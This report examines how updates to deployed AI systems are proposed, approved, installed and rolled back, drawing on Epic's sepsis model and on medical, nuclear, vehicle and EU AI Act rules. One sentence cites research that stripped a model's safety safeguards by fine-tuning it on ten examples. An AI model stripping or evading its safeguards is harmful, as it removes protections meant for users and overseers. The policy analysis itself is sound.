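# Who approves updates to deployed AI systems, and how well the updates are checked

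## What an update is, who can decide on it, and how it is checked

An AI system usually keeps changing after people start using it. Its maker may retrain the model, correct a fault, tighten a safeguard or rewrite the standing instructions that steer a chatbot, often remotely and within minutes. An *update* is any change to a system already in use, including changes to its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), instructions, settings, data and safeguards. The definition has to be broad because users deal with the whole system, not just the model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists preprocessing code, alert thresholds, data interfaces and software dependencies among the things that can change what a user sees.

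Three parties may have a say in an update. The *developer* builds the system and prepares its updates. The *local operator*, which may be a hospital, a fleet depot or a military unit, runs the system where people use it. The *regulator* is a public body with legal power over the product. The developer and the regulator are both *remote authorities*, meaning bodies away from the place of use that can approve, impose or forbid an update. It matters which of them is meant, because only the developer has something to sell.

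### One update in a hospital

Sepsis, the organ failure that an infection can cause, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and can trigger an alert. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, and several independent evaluations then found that it predicted sepsis poorly. Epic released version 2 in November 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the new version at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied it at a fifth in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

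The developer proposed the update. One suspected fault of version 1 was that it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a warning that relies on the order comes late. A local operator can also propose an update by reporting a fault, and a regulator with the legal power can order a repair.

Epic tested version 2 at three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. (The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A customer, the nine-hospital group Mass General Brigham, ran the second test. Epic set the model's design and inputs, and the group trained it on about 250,000 of its own past patient encounters. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes without showing clinicians the results.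 Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89, slightly better than Epic's figure. But at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of encounters, and only about one flag in nine was correct. The AUROC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used, so whoever chooses the test has some influence over the result.

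Hospitals have good reason to repeat the developer's tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's models were less accurate and more variable in real use than the company had reported. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies warn that a site cannot assume a new version's benefits will carry over to its own practice.

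Approval is also split between Epic, which signs off the release, and each hospital, which decides whether to use it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for heart clinics, leaves local authorisation with the institution even where the vendor supplies the updates, and recommends that the institution keep its own record of the version in use. A regulator may add a third approval if the law treats the tool as a medical device. In both published accounts of version 2, Epic and the hospitals make the decisions, and the ethics boards mentioned approved the research, not the model.

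An approval test needs a pass mark, which need not require an improvement. The *non-inferiority margin* is the largest loss of performance that the test accepts. Suppose a hospital accepts any version that scores no more than 0.02 below the last one. Four updates that each lose 0.015 would all pass, but together they would lower a model's score from 0.89 to 0.83. *Bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, means this kind of gradual decline across successive updates that each passed their own test.

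Each hospital installed the update on its own schedule. Oregon Health & Science University switched its alerts to version 2 around the end of August 2023, MetroHealth in Cleveland that October, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta about August 2024 and the University of Michigan in November 2024. With vehicles and other connected machines, the developer can often control installation, because it can send an *over-the-air update* through a network without a workshop visit. A careful developer uses a *staged rollout*, sending the update to a small share of systems first and to more if no fault appears. McDermid and Parsons (2023), in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, say the site still needs local rules on when an update may become active, an on-site testing ground for changes, briefings for staff whose machine now behaves differently, and a procedure for fleets running a mix of old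 and new versions.

Someone then has to monitor the updated model. Version 2 beat version 1 on every measure at all four of the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, however, Michigan would need to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Each site had trained its own copy, so the gap does not show how a single model would perform across sites. It does mean that a threshold borrowed from another hospital could miss many patients or produce far too many alerts. The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers measured version 2 after it had gone live. By then its alerts could influence who received cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis.

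An AI system may go unmonitored if the developer and the hospital don't agree beforehand who will monitor it. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, advises hospitals to discuss monitoring duties when they negotiate the contract, and to stay in contact with the developer so that they hear of model changes that call for an unplanned check. The guidance is voluntary, as is the hospital certification that the Joint Commission has since launched, according to the trade magazine 24x7. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* notes that a new analyser or a different mix of patients can also reduce accuracy, even if the vendor changes nothing, and may need a different response.

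The last step is *rollback*, returning a system to an earlier version. The four health systems were well placed to do this because version 1 kept computing scores in the background after its alerts stopped. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a rollback plan for every update and thresholds, set in advance, at which a department suspends the tool. The developer can also decide to pull a release from all its customers, and a regulator with the necessary power can order a product out of use.

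### Four powers

The hospital case involves four separate powers: proposing an update, approving it, installing or refusing it, and reversing it. Calling them all "control" can obscure that a body may hold some but not others, as three common arrangements show.

| Power | Sepsis model, version 2 | Chatbot on the developer's servers | Product under a regulator's prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Epic | Developer | Usually the developer |
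| Approve | Epic for release, hospital for use | Developer | Regulator |
| Install or refuse | Hospital | Developer | Developer or local operator, depending on delivery |
| Reverse | Hospital, as long as version 1 remains available | Developer | Developer or local operator, sometimes on the regulator's order |

A hospital that uses a chatbot through the developer's website has none of these powers, though it can stop using the chatbot. It may not know that an update has happened. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, a test of language models on medical questions, found that performance varied between releases with the same model name. It suggests that hospitals wanting more control run an open model on their own machines and write the instructions themselves. The hospital can then decide when to install or reverse an update, but it also has to do the work involved.

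*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) gives an economic argument for keeping such powers apart. It divides any decision into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. Fama and Jensen argue that when the people who initiate and carry out decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, organisations survive by giving ratification and monitoring to somebody else. This seems to favour an outside approver for updates, since the harm from a model that misses a case of sepsis falls mainly on the patient, not the developer. But they also think that when the knowledge that matters sits with a few people who bear the risk, it is cheaper to let those people handle all four steps. They were explaining which private organisations survive competition, not which ones are safe. Their list also has monitoring where the list of powers over updates has reversal.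 This difference matters because a hospital that can monitor an update but not reverse it can only report the problems it finds.

Approving an update and reversing one also require different kinds of attention. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman distinguishes the person who makes a decision when an automated vehicle prompts them from the supervisor who must notice trouble unprompted. He is writing about operating vehicles, but the distinction fits updates well. An approver responds to a request, but no request arrives when an installed update starts to go wrong, so the power to reverse it is of little use unless somebody is watching.

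### Why AI makes the question harder

A small change to an AI model can alter behaviour far removed from what the change was meant to affect. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) describes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that learns from new data overwrites what it had learned before and suddenly performs badly. An update to another product can also change a model's performance. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning models* tested breast-cancer models built on images from one version of a scanner's software on images from the next version. Two models did better and one did worse, although nobody had changed the models.

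Performance also depends on the site. Hatherley and Sparrow discuss what other writers call "the update problem", the question of how to regulate a medical system that keeps changing after approval, and add that copies at different hospitals will also come to differ from one another. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used Epic's version 2. If all of them trained it locally, as the five in the two studies did, a regulator that approved version 2 would have approved a way of producing 95 different models. Hatherley and Sparrow consider training all the copies together, which would give every site the same model while each hospital kept its own data. However, many clinics could not afford the equipment, and a model that suits everyone on average may serve some groups of patients worse than a local one would.

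A chatbot on the developer's servers has the opposite problem. One release can reach every user at once, and an error then appears everywhere before anyone at a single site can notice it. The developer may also withdraw the old version, in which case a local operator can't keep using it, even with the legal right to refuse the update.

### Forms of review, from lightest to heaviest

With internal sign-off, the developer's own staff approve the update and don't have to tell anyone outside beforehand. With notification, the developer must also inform a regulator or the local operators, who may object, but it does not need their agreement. Under *delegated review*, a regulator entrusts the safety review to the developer's own staff or to a private body. The regulator gains expertise and speed but relies on people whom the developer often pays.

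Under a *pre-authorised change plan*, the regulator approves a plan once, and the developer may then make the listed kinds of update without a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls this a "predetermined change control plan". According to the summary of FDA guidance in *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, such a plan sets out the intended modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. The strictest form is *prior approval*, under which nobody may install an update until a regulator has agreed to it. McDermid and Parsons expect regulators in nuclear power and aviation to want to examine any change to an autonomous system before it goes live.

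Most regimes mix these forms, so it matters a great deal who sorts the updates. Laws often use the term *substantial modification* for a change large enough to trigger a new assessment or new duties. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a service that sorted updates in a similar way. A change to the model's architecture led to full retesting of diagnostic accuracy, while a corrected coding error did not. This saves effort, but it relies on someone being able to tell from an update's description how much it will change the system's behaviour. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, is stricter and calls for repeating every original test whenever a model is refined, even if it is only recalibrated.

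Review deadlines and commercial pressure also affect how well any of these forms works. A *review deadline* is a date by which a reviewer must decide, or after which the release may go ahead without a decision. The second kind is much harsher, because a reviewer who is too slow has in effect approved the release. *Commercial pressure* comes from sales, rivals, fees or launch dates, and can affect developers, checkers and regulators.

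Heavier review is not always safer, because it can delay an update that repairs a hazard. In May 2025, two and a half years after releasing the better version, Epic counted 125 organisations still on version 1, and in August it counted more than 100. Mass General Brigham finished its silent test 21 months after the release. Each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to research that Dutta and colleagues cite. These figures can't be used to calculate a number of deaths, since neither study tested whether version 2 saves lives. The hospitals themselves chose when to switch, so local choice can also be slow.

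### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these questions with several methods, which differ in what they can prove. Some use formal models to derive who should decide, or how long a review should last, from stated assumptions about costs and knowledge. A formal model can show which assumption most affects the conclusion, but not whether that assumption is true. Simulations test a review rule on thousands of invented updates, and are good at revealing slow effects, such as bio-creep, that a single hospital might never notice.

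Field experiments give the strongest evidence of cause and effect because researchers assign a rule at random, such as who pays an inspector. The findings hold for the setting the researchers chose. In a natural experiment, a legislature or an agency makes the change, such as a new deadline, and researchers compare what happened with and without it, but something else may have changed at the same time. Records and surveys, such as Epic's customer figures, count what organisations do but seldom show why. A case report can trace one failure through every step and prove that it can happen, but can't show how often it does.

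Much of this evidence comes from drug regulation, pollution control, aviation and ordinary software, where researchers can study decades of decisions. Findings about people, such as how a reviewer behaves as a deadline approaches, probably apply fairly well to AI. Findings about how much review is enough are riskier to apply, because a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while an AI model may change.

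## Written rules for updates to medical devices, nuclear plants and vehicles

Regulators of medical devices, nuclear plants and vehicles dealt with changes to approved products long before those products contained AI. Each regime has a test that separates the changes a developer or local operator may make alone from those that must go to a regulator first. The party that wants the change nearly always applies the test itself, so how well changes are checked depends heavily on how the test is worded and whether anybody reviews the answer later.

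### The US test for medical devices

Developers usually bring a medical device to the American market through a 510(k), in which they show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After clearance, they need a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to the intended use. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, and any later change that affects their safety or effectiveness needs a supplement to that approval, even if the effect is not significant, unless an exception applies.

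FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply "could significantly affect" to software, because the phrase is open to interpretation. The guidance centers on a flowchart. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that under the 2016 draft, a change that only strengthens cybersecurity would typically not need a submission. A submission would likely be needed if the change could create or alter a hazardous situation, required a new safeguard against one, or affected how the device works clinically. The draft's question on safeguards, quoted in the trade magazine MPO, covers only hazards that could cause "significant harm".

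Under the draft, a developer that only wants to return its device to the specifications of the last cleared version will most likely not need a new 510(k). Rolling back is therefore usually easier than releasing a new update, which seems right when an update is faulty, since the FDA has already reviewed the older version. Rolling back doesn't help if conditions have changed in the meantime, for instance because the hospital has bought new scanners.

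The developer answers these questions itself. If it decides no submission is needed, it documents the change and releases the update, and the FDA may not review the reasoning unless there is an inspection or an accident.

This works well enough for a corrected display or a faster database, but badly for retraining, because retraining is meant to change clinical performance. A developer that retrained its model every three months could face four submissions a year.

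### Change plans

Congress dealt with this problem in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows a developer to submit a pre-authorised change plan to the FDA along with its device. The agency's current guidance on these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It replaced a 2024 edition, and both describe a plan with the same three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current edition also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a submission. The details below come from the 2024 edition.

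The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a limited number, each specific enough to test. The developer should state how often it expects to update, whether software or a person will carry out the update, and whether every device will get the same version. A plan can allow a model to differ between hospitals if the developer explains which local conditions justify it. For a product like Epic's locally trained sepsis model, the agency could approve the training method and its limits without seeing each hospital's copy.

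The *modification protocol* sets out how the developer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance testing and delivery of the update, and it sets the pass marks in advance. The developer should keep the test data away from the people who train the model. If a version fails, the developer must record the failure and must not release that version, but may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

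In the *impact assessment*, the developer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The developer compares the unmodified device with a version containing each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. Assessing them together is sensible because two changes that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination. For a neural network, however, the developer can do little more than predict the combined effect before training the later versions.

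The changes in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. If the FDA and the developer can't agree on a plan, the agency may still authorise the device without one.

### A retraining inside the plan, and one outside it

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a patient monitor for intensive care. Its model reads heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The alarm goes off too often, and the plan lets the developer retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must have significantly fewer of them, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it catches) must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

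The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original model catches 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. The developer would have to show that the retrained model catches more than 88%. A test result of 89.5% would not be enough if the uncertainty range was 87% to 92%, because the true figure could be below 88%. If the range was 88.5% to 90.5%, and false alarms had clearly fallen, the model would pass. The developer would update the label, inform users, file the results in its own records and release the new version without asking the FDA.

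Now suppose the developer retrains the model, finds that it can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan has no method for testing predictions, and the new claim would change what doctors use the monitor for. The developer therefore needs a new submission, even though the new model may be better than the old one in every respect.

A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the developer tested it. In another FDA example, the plan allows a developer to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but the developer establishes the correct answers in its test data by a different method than the plan specifies. The FDA would require a new submission for this too. A developer that departs from its plan and releases the update anyway will generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which the agency can seize.

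In the monitor example, each update is compared with the original device rather than the last version, so small losses can't accumulate. In the earlier illustration of bio-creep, a fixed floor of 0.87 would have stopped the second of the four updates. This protection can end once the FDA clears a later 510(k) for the device with its changes included, because new submissions can then use that version as the baseline.

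Under the plan, no outsider checks the test results. The FDA reviews the test in advance, and the developer then runs it, grades the results and acts on them. If the developer later makes a submission for some other change, it should summarise the updates it has already made, but the agency does not intend to re-examine whether they were adequate. The quality of the check therefore depends on the pass marks in the plan and on the developer applying them honestly.

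The guidance gives hospitals little formal power either. It lists many questions for developers to consider, including whether users can opt out of an update and whether there are criteria for rolling one back, but a developer could answer no to both and still, in principle, obtain a plan.

### Generative AI, Britain and the EU

Change plans suit a developer that controls its own model. Many newer products rely on another company's general-purpose model. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that this company may update the model after the device is on sale. The device's developer can hardly list in advance the changes that another company will choose. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that such a device can change through its prompts, guardrails or the way it retrieves information.

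On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and it is taking comments until 19 October. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could cover the underlying model as well as the device. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no policy, so the existing submission test still applies. More advice may follow, since AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

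In the EU, private companies called notified bodies, which developers choose and pay, assess most medical devices above the lowest risk class. For the riskier ones, the developer needs the notified body's agreement before making a change that could affect safety or performance. The EU's AI Act has its own version of the change plan. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the developer specified in advance and the first assessment covered do not count as a substantial modification. Once these duties apply, developers will therefore have a strong reason to write a broad list of planned changes, and assessors will need to resist this.

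Britain also uses private assessors, called approved bodies. Its medical regulator, the MHRA, published principles for change plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023, but these don't by themselves exempt developers from any requirements. The regulators are still trying to align their rules. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has issued guidance on change plans for software. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) describes American and British officials discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI.

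### Nuclear plants: the local operator applies the test

In American nuclear power, the utility that runs a plant holds its licence and classifies changes to it. A supplier can't alter the plant's equipment remotely on its own authority. The main rule is section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the utility may change the plant or its procedures without a licence amendment only if the change doesn't require amending the technical specifications in the licence and doesn't meet any of eight criteria.

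The criteria refer to the plant's final safety analysis report, a long document that describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and the equipment that would contain them. The plant must get the NRC's approval first if a change would:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed in the report;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
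3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already analysed;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material; or
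8. depart from a method of calculation that the report used to establish the plant's safety.

Meeting any one criterion is enough to require approval. The eighth is the most relevant to AI because it prevents a plant operator from making a change look safe by switching to a calculation that gives more favorable results. An equivalent rule for AI would bar developers from changing a model and its benchmark at the same time without approval.

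A 1999 revision introduced the word "minimal". According to the Federal Register (1999), the older test was whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", so even a tiny increase in the probability of an accident could mean that a plant needed the regulator's approval. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a section of its inspection manual, clarifies the new criteria.

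NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, sets numerical thresholds for some of them. For the consequences of an accident, an increase is broadly minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the plant's calculated radiation dose and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose is 10 rem and the limit is 25, the gap is 15, so the plant may add 1.5 without NRC approval. The next change starts from 11.5 and may add only 1.35. Four such changes would bring the dose to about 15.2, and further changes would never bring it to 25. The baseline moves with each change, as in the bio-creep example, but the permitted steps shrink as the dose approaches the limit. A developer could use the same rule for AI wherever there is a level of performance below which nobody should use the system.

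In practice, plant staff first screen the change by asking whether it could adversely affect any function that the safety report relies on. If not, they record the answer and go ahead. If it could, they evaluate the change in writing against the eight criteria. The plant must keep these evaluations and send the NRC a summary of them at least every 24 months.

NRC inspectors later check a sample of the written evaluations. They also check a sample of the changes that the plant screened out, because a change screened out by mistake is never assessed against the eight criteria. A plant that should have asked for approval has broken the rule even if the change turns out to be harmless. The NRC treats such a violation seriously because it deprived the agency of the chance to review the change.

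Inspectors who check only a sample of changes can miss problems. The operator of the San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators between 2009 and 2011 and decided that most of the redesign met none of the criteria for prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, engineers found unexpected wear in many others, and the plant never restarted. The NRC's Inspector General concluded in 2014 that inspectors had looked at the plant's paperwork in 2009 and missed an opportunity to question it. Prior approval might not have prevented the failure, because the design relied on a computer code that underestimated the speed of the steam, and an NRC reviewer might well have accepted the same code.

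The rule may soon change because a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole and issue final rules by late November 2026.

I don't expect the eight criteria to transfer easily to a chatbot. They work because a reactor has a fixed purpose and a safety report that lists what can go wrong. An AI model with a narrow task, such as reading one type of scan, could have a similar report. But nobody has a complete list of the types of failure a general-purpose model can have, so nobody could say with confidence that an update creates no failure "of a different type".

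### Vehicles under UN Regulation No. 156

Most of Europe, Japan and several other countries approve vehicles by type. A carmaker submits a model to a national approval authority, whose certificate then covers every car built to the same design. Software complicates this because an update can change the design after the car has left the factory. *UN Regulation No 156*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), addresses this in the countries that apply it. It entered into force on 22 January 2021. According to itemis, a software company, the regulation covers both over-the-air updates and updates made by cable in a workshop.

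The authority approves the carmaker's process before it approves any vehicle. The carmaker must have a software update management system, a set of procedures for recording versions, finding the vehicles that need an update, checking compatibility and judging the effect on safety. It must send the authority a description of the system and a declaration of compliance, and show that the system works. According to the engineering firm Intecs Solutions (2021), the resulting certificate lasts at most three years before the carmaker must seek an extension.

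The carmaker then assesses each update itself. If the update does not affect anything the vehicle's approvals cover, the carmaker records it and sends it out. An update that does affect an approval, such as a change to the brakes or steering, has to go to the authority. The authority may accept that the vehicle still complies, or it may ask for more tests and extend the approval. Inspectors can use an identification number called the RXSWIN to look up which approval-relevant software a car should have.

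The rules also cover delivery. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. The carmaker must be able to tell the user what an update is for before it runs, and must prevent driving during installation if that would be dangerous. The owner therefore has a right to information but no general right to refuse an update, and the carmaker does not have to keep the old version available once the new one is working.

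Updates are harder to regulate once a car is registered, because type approval covers the design but national registration law then applies to the car. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, argued that countries would have to harmonise these laws before carmakers could send approval-relevant updates to registered vehicles. UN experts have since worked on the problem. A question in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* concerns the amended regulation, which requires a carmaker to have an RXSWIN (a software identification number) for each approval it assesses when updating registered vehicles, unless it plans no updates for that system.

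Some basic questions about approvals remained open in 2026. A document for the May meeting of the UN's vehicle automation group listed the continued validity of approvals and how to number approvals for software updates among the matters under discussion, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At another UN meeting, several delegations opposed automatically recognizing the management-system certificates that other countries issue to carmakers, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The EU has nonetheless extended its requirement for an update management system to trailers, starting in July 2024 for new types and July 2026 for new registrations, according to Haldex's *What is R156?*.

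UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, and in January 2026 a UN working party agreed the text of a broader regulation on automated driving systems. The broader text relies on an audited safety management system, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring in use. All three matter for updates because a developer that changes the driving software has to show that its safety argument still holds, which a driving test at the time of approval could not show on its own.

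### China: filing for most updates, approval for some

China does not apply the UN regulation, but it asks carmakers similar questions. Since April 2022, carmakers have had to file information about their update systems, their vehicle models and each over-the-air update with a centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. If an update does not change the vehicle's regulated performance, the carmaker may release it after filing. If it changes performance in an area such as safety or energy use, the carmaker must also supply evidence that the vehicle still complies. Updates to automated driving at level 3 or above, where the car drives itself under some conditions without constant supervision, need the ministry's approval.

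This is stricter than the UN system in one respect, because the authorities learn about minor updates before release. A record of every update would make faults much easier to trace. But the carmaker still writes the description of its own update, and filing it does not mean the authorities review it.

The ministry and China's market regulator, which handles recalls, tightened the rules in February 2025. Carmakers must file an update before sending it, and may not use updates to conceal a defect. A mandatory national standard on vehicle software updates, GB 44496, has applied to newly approved models since January 2026 and covers much of what the UN regulation covers.

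### The United States: self-certification and recall

Under US vehicle safety law, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. No regulator approves a car before it goes on sale, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) may test it later. Updates work the same way, so a carmaker can add a driving feature to cars people already own without asking the agency first. It may not knowingly disable safety equipment that the standards require. But no federal standard specifies how well a driving model must perform, so carmakers have nothing specific to certify for most AI updates.

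The main control on vehicles is recall. If a carmaker decides that its vehicles have a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, it must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and repair the fault for free. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. A repair by over-the-air update is still legally a recall, even if the owner never visits a garage.

The carmaker therefore has to decide whether an update repairs a safety defect, not whether it is large enough to need approval. It may be tempted to call a repair an ordinary improvement, since that avoids the report and the bad publicity. In 2021 Tesla sent out an update that helped its cars detect the lights of emergency vehicles, and NHTSA wrote to ask why the company had not filed a recall. China's ban on concealing defects through updates addresses the same temptation.

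Under a recall system, a carmaker that finds a fault in its driving software can repair it the same day, while a carmaker under type approval may have to wait for an extension of its approval. But an unsafe update can also reach every car before anyone outside the company has looked at it, and the agency usually learns of the problem from crashes and complaints. Judging how often recalls happen, and whether they work, requires records of updates in use.

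A private owner is free to leave a recall repair undone, but a dealer may not deliver a new car with an open recall, and a rental company with 35 or more vehicles may not rent out a vehicle that has one. Under these rules, refusal is a private choice until other people begin to bear the risk, which is also a reasonable principle for a hospital or a robotaxi fleet.

### The regimes side by side

The biggest difference is that a nuclear plant's operator judges changes to its own equipment and would suffer serious damage if it judged wrongly, while in medicine and road transport the developer usually judges changes to equipment that other people are using. Under all the regimes in the table, a change that requires permission can't go ahead just because the regulator hasn't replied, so the deadlines mostly apply to reports and certificates.

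| Regime | Who classifies the change | Who approves it | Deadline | May the local operator refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device, no change plan | Developer | FDA if the change meets the submission test, otherwise the developer | The FDA aims to decide most 510(k)s within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the developer | Depends on the product and contract |
| US medical device, change within a plan | Developer, using the plan | FDA approves the plan, developer each update | None before release, unless the plan sets one | Depends on the product and contract; the FDA only suggests that developers consider an opt-out |
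| EU medical device | Developer | Notified body for significant changes to riskier devices | No date after which approval is automatic | Depends on the product and contract |
| US nuclear plant | The plant | NRC if the change meets any criterion, otherwise the plant | Summary of changes to the NRC at least every 24 months | Yes, unless the NRC orders the change |
| Vehicle under UN Regulation No. 156 | Carmaker | Approval authority if the update affects an approval, otherwise the carmaker | Process certificate lasts at most three years | Owner has a right to information, but no general right to refuse |
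| Vehicle in China | Carmaker, in its filing | Ministry for automated driving at level 3 or above; other updates need filing, some with evidence | Filing before release | The filing rules give the owner no veto |
| Vehicle in the US | Carmaker | Nobody outside the carmaker | Report of a safety defect within five working days | Private owner may leave a recall repair undone; larger rental fleets may not rent the car out |

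## Written rules for updates to general-purpose AI models

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, lawmakers have mostly left the safety assessment to the developer and required it to publish or share the results. Neither the EU nor the US has a standing rule that a regulator must approve an update to such a model before release. The rules differ in whether an update triggers any duty, how large the update must be to do so, and what a government can do if it objects.

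### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for AI systems and for the models inside them. A *high-risk system* is either a product for a sensitive use that the Act lists, such as sorting job applicants or marking exams, or a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates. In the rules for these systems, a *substantial modification* is a change made after the system goes on sale that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

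A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the requirements. For most of the listed uses, the developer does this assessment itself. Anyone else who substantially modifies the system takes on the developer's duties. For example, a recruitment firm might buy a CV-sorting tool and retrain it on its own hiring records, which the developer had not planned for. If the retraining affects the tool's compliance, for instance by making it less accurate, the firm becomes legally responsible for the tool. A firm that starts using an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants is in a similar position, even though it has not changed the model.

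These duties do not apply yet. When they do, most systems already on sale will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers will therefore have a reason not to update an old system, even when an update would make it safer.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. Every developer must keep its technical documentation up to date and give companies that build on the model the information they need. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

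In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run and including everything the same developer does to the model afterwards. An update therefore doesn't restart the process, whether or not it is a substantial modification. The developer's duties continue even if it calls the update minor, but the Act doesn't require a fresh assessment at any particular point.

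Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the legal provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its own modification, such as documenting the new training data.

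The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach this threshold. The test is easy to apply, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Under the guidelines, a company that did this to someone else's model would not become its provider.

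Detail on updates comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For each model with systemic risk, a signatory writes a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. The examples in the Code include:

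- a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools, including through further training or more computation at the time of use;
- a material change in how people use the model or what products it is part of;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one; and
- new evidence that the original tests or safeguards were weaker than the developer believed.

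If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. It then has five business days to send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed. The six-month rule offers some protection against bio-creep, in which a series of individually acceptable updates gradually makes a model worse.

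The Code's triggers suit AI much better than a threshold based on computation. But the developer decides what is "material", and the AI Office does not have to approve the report it receives.

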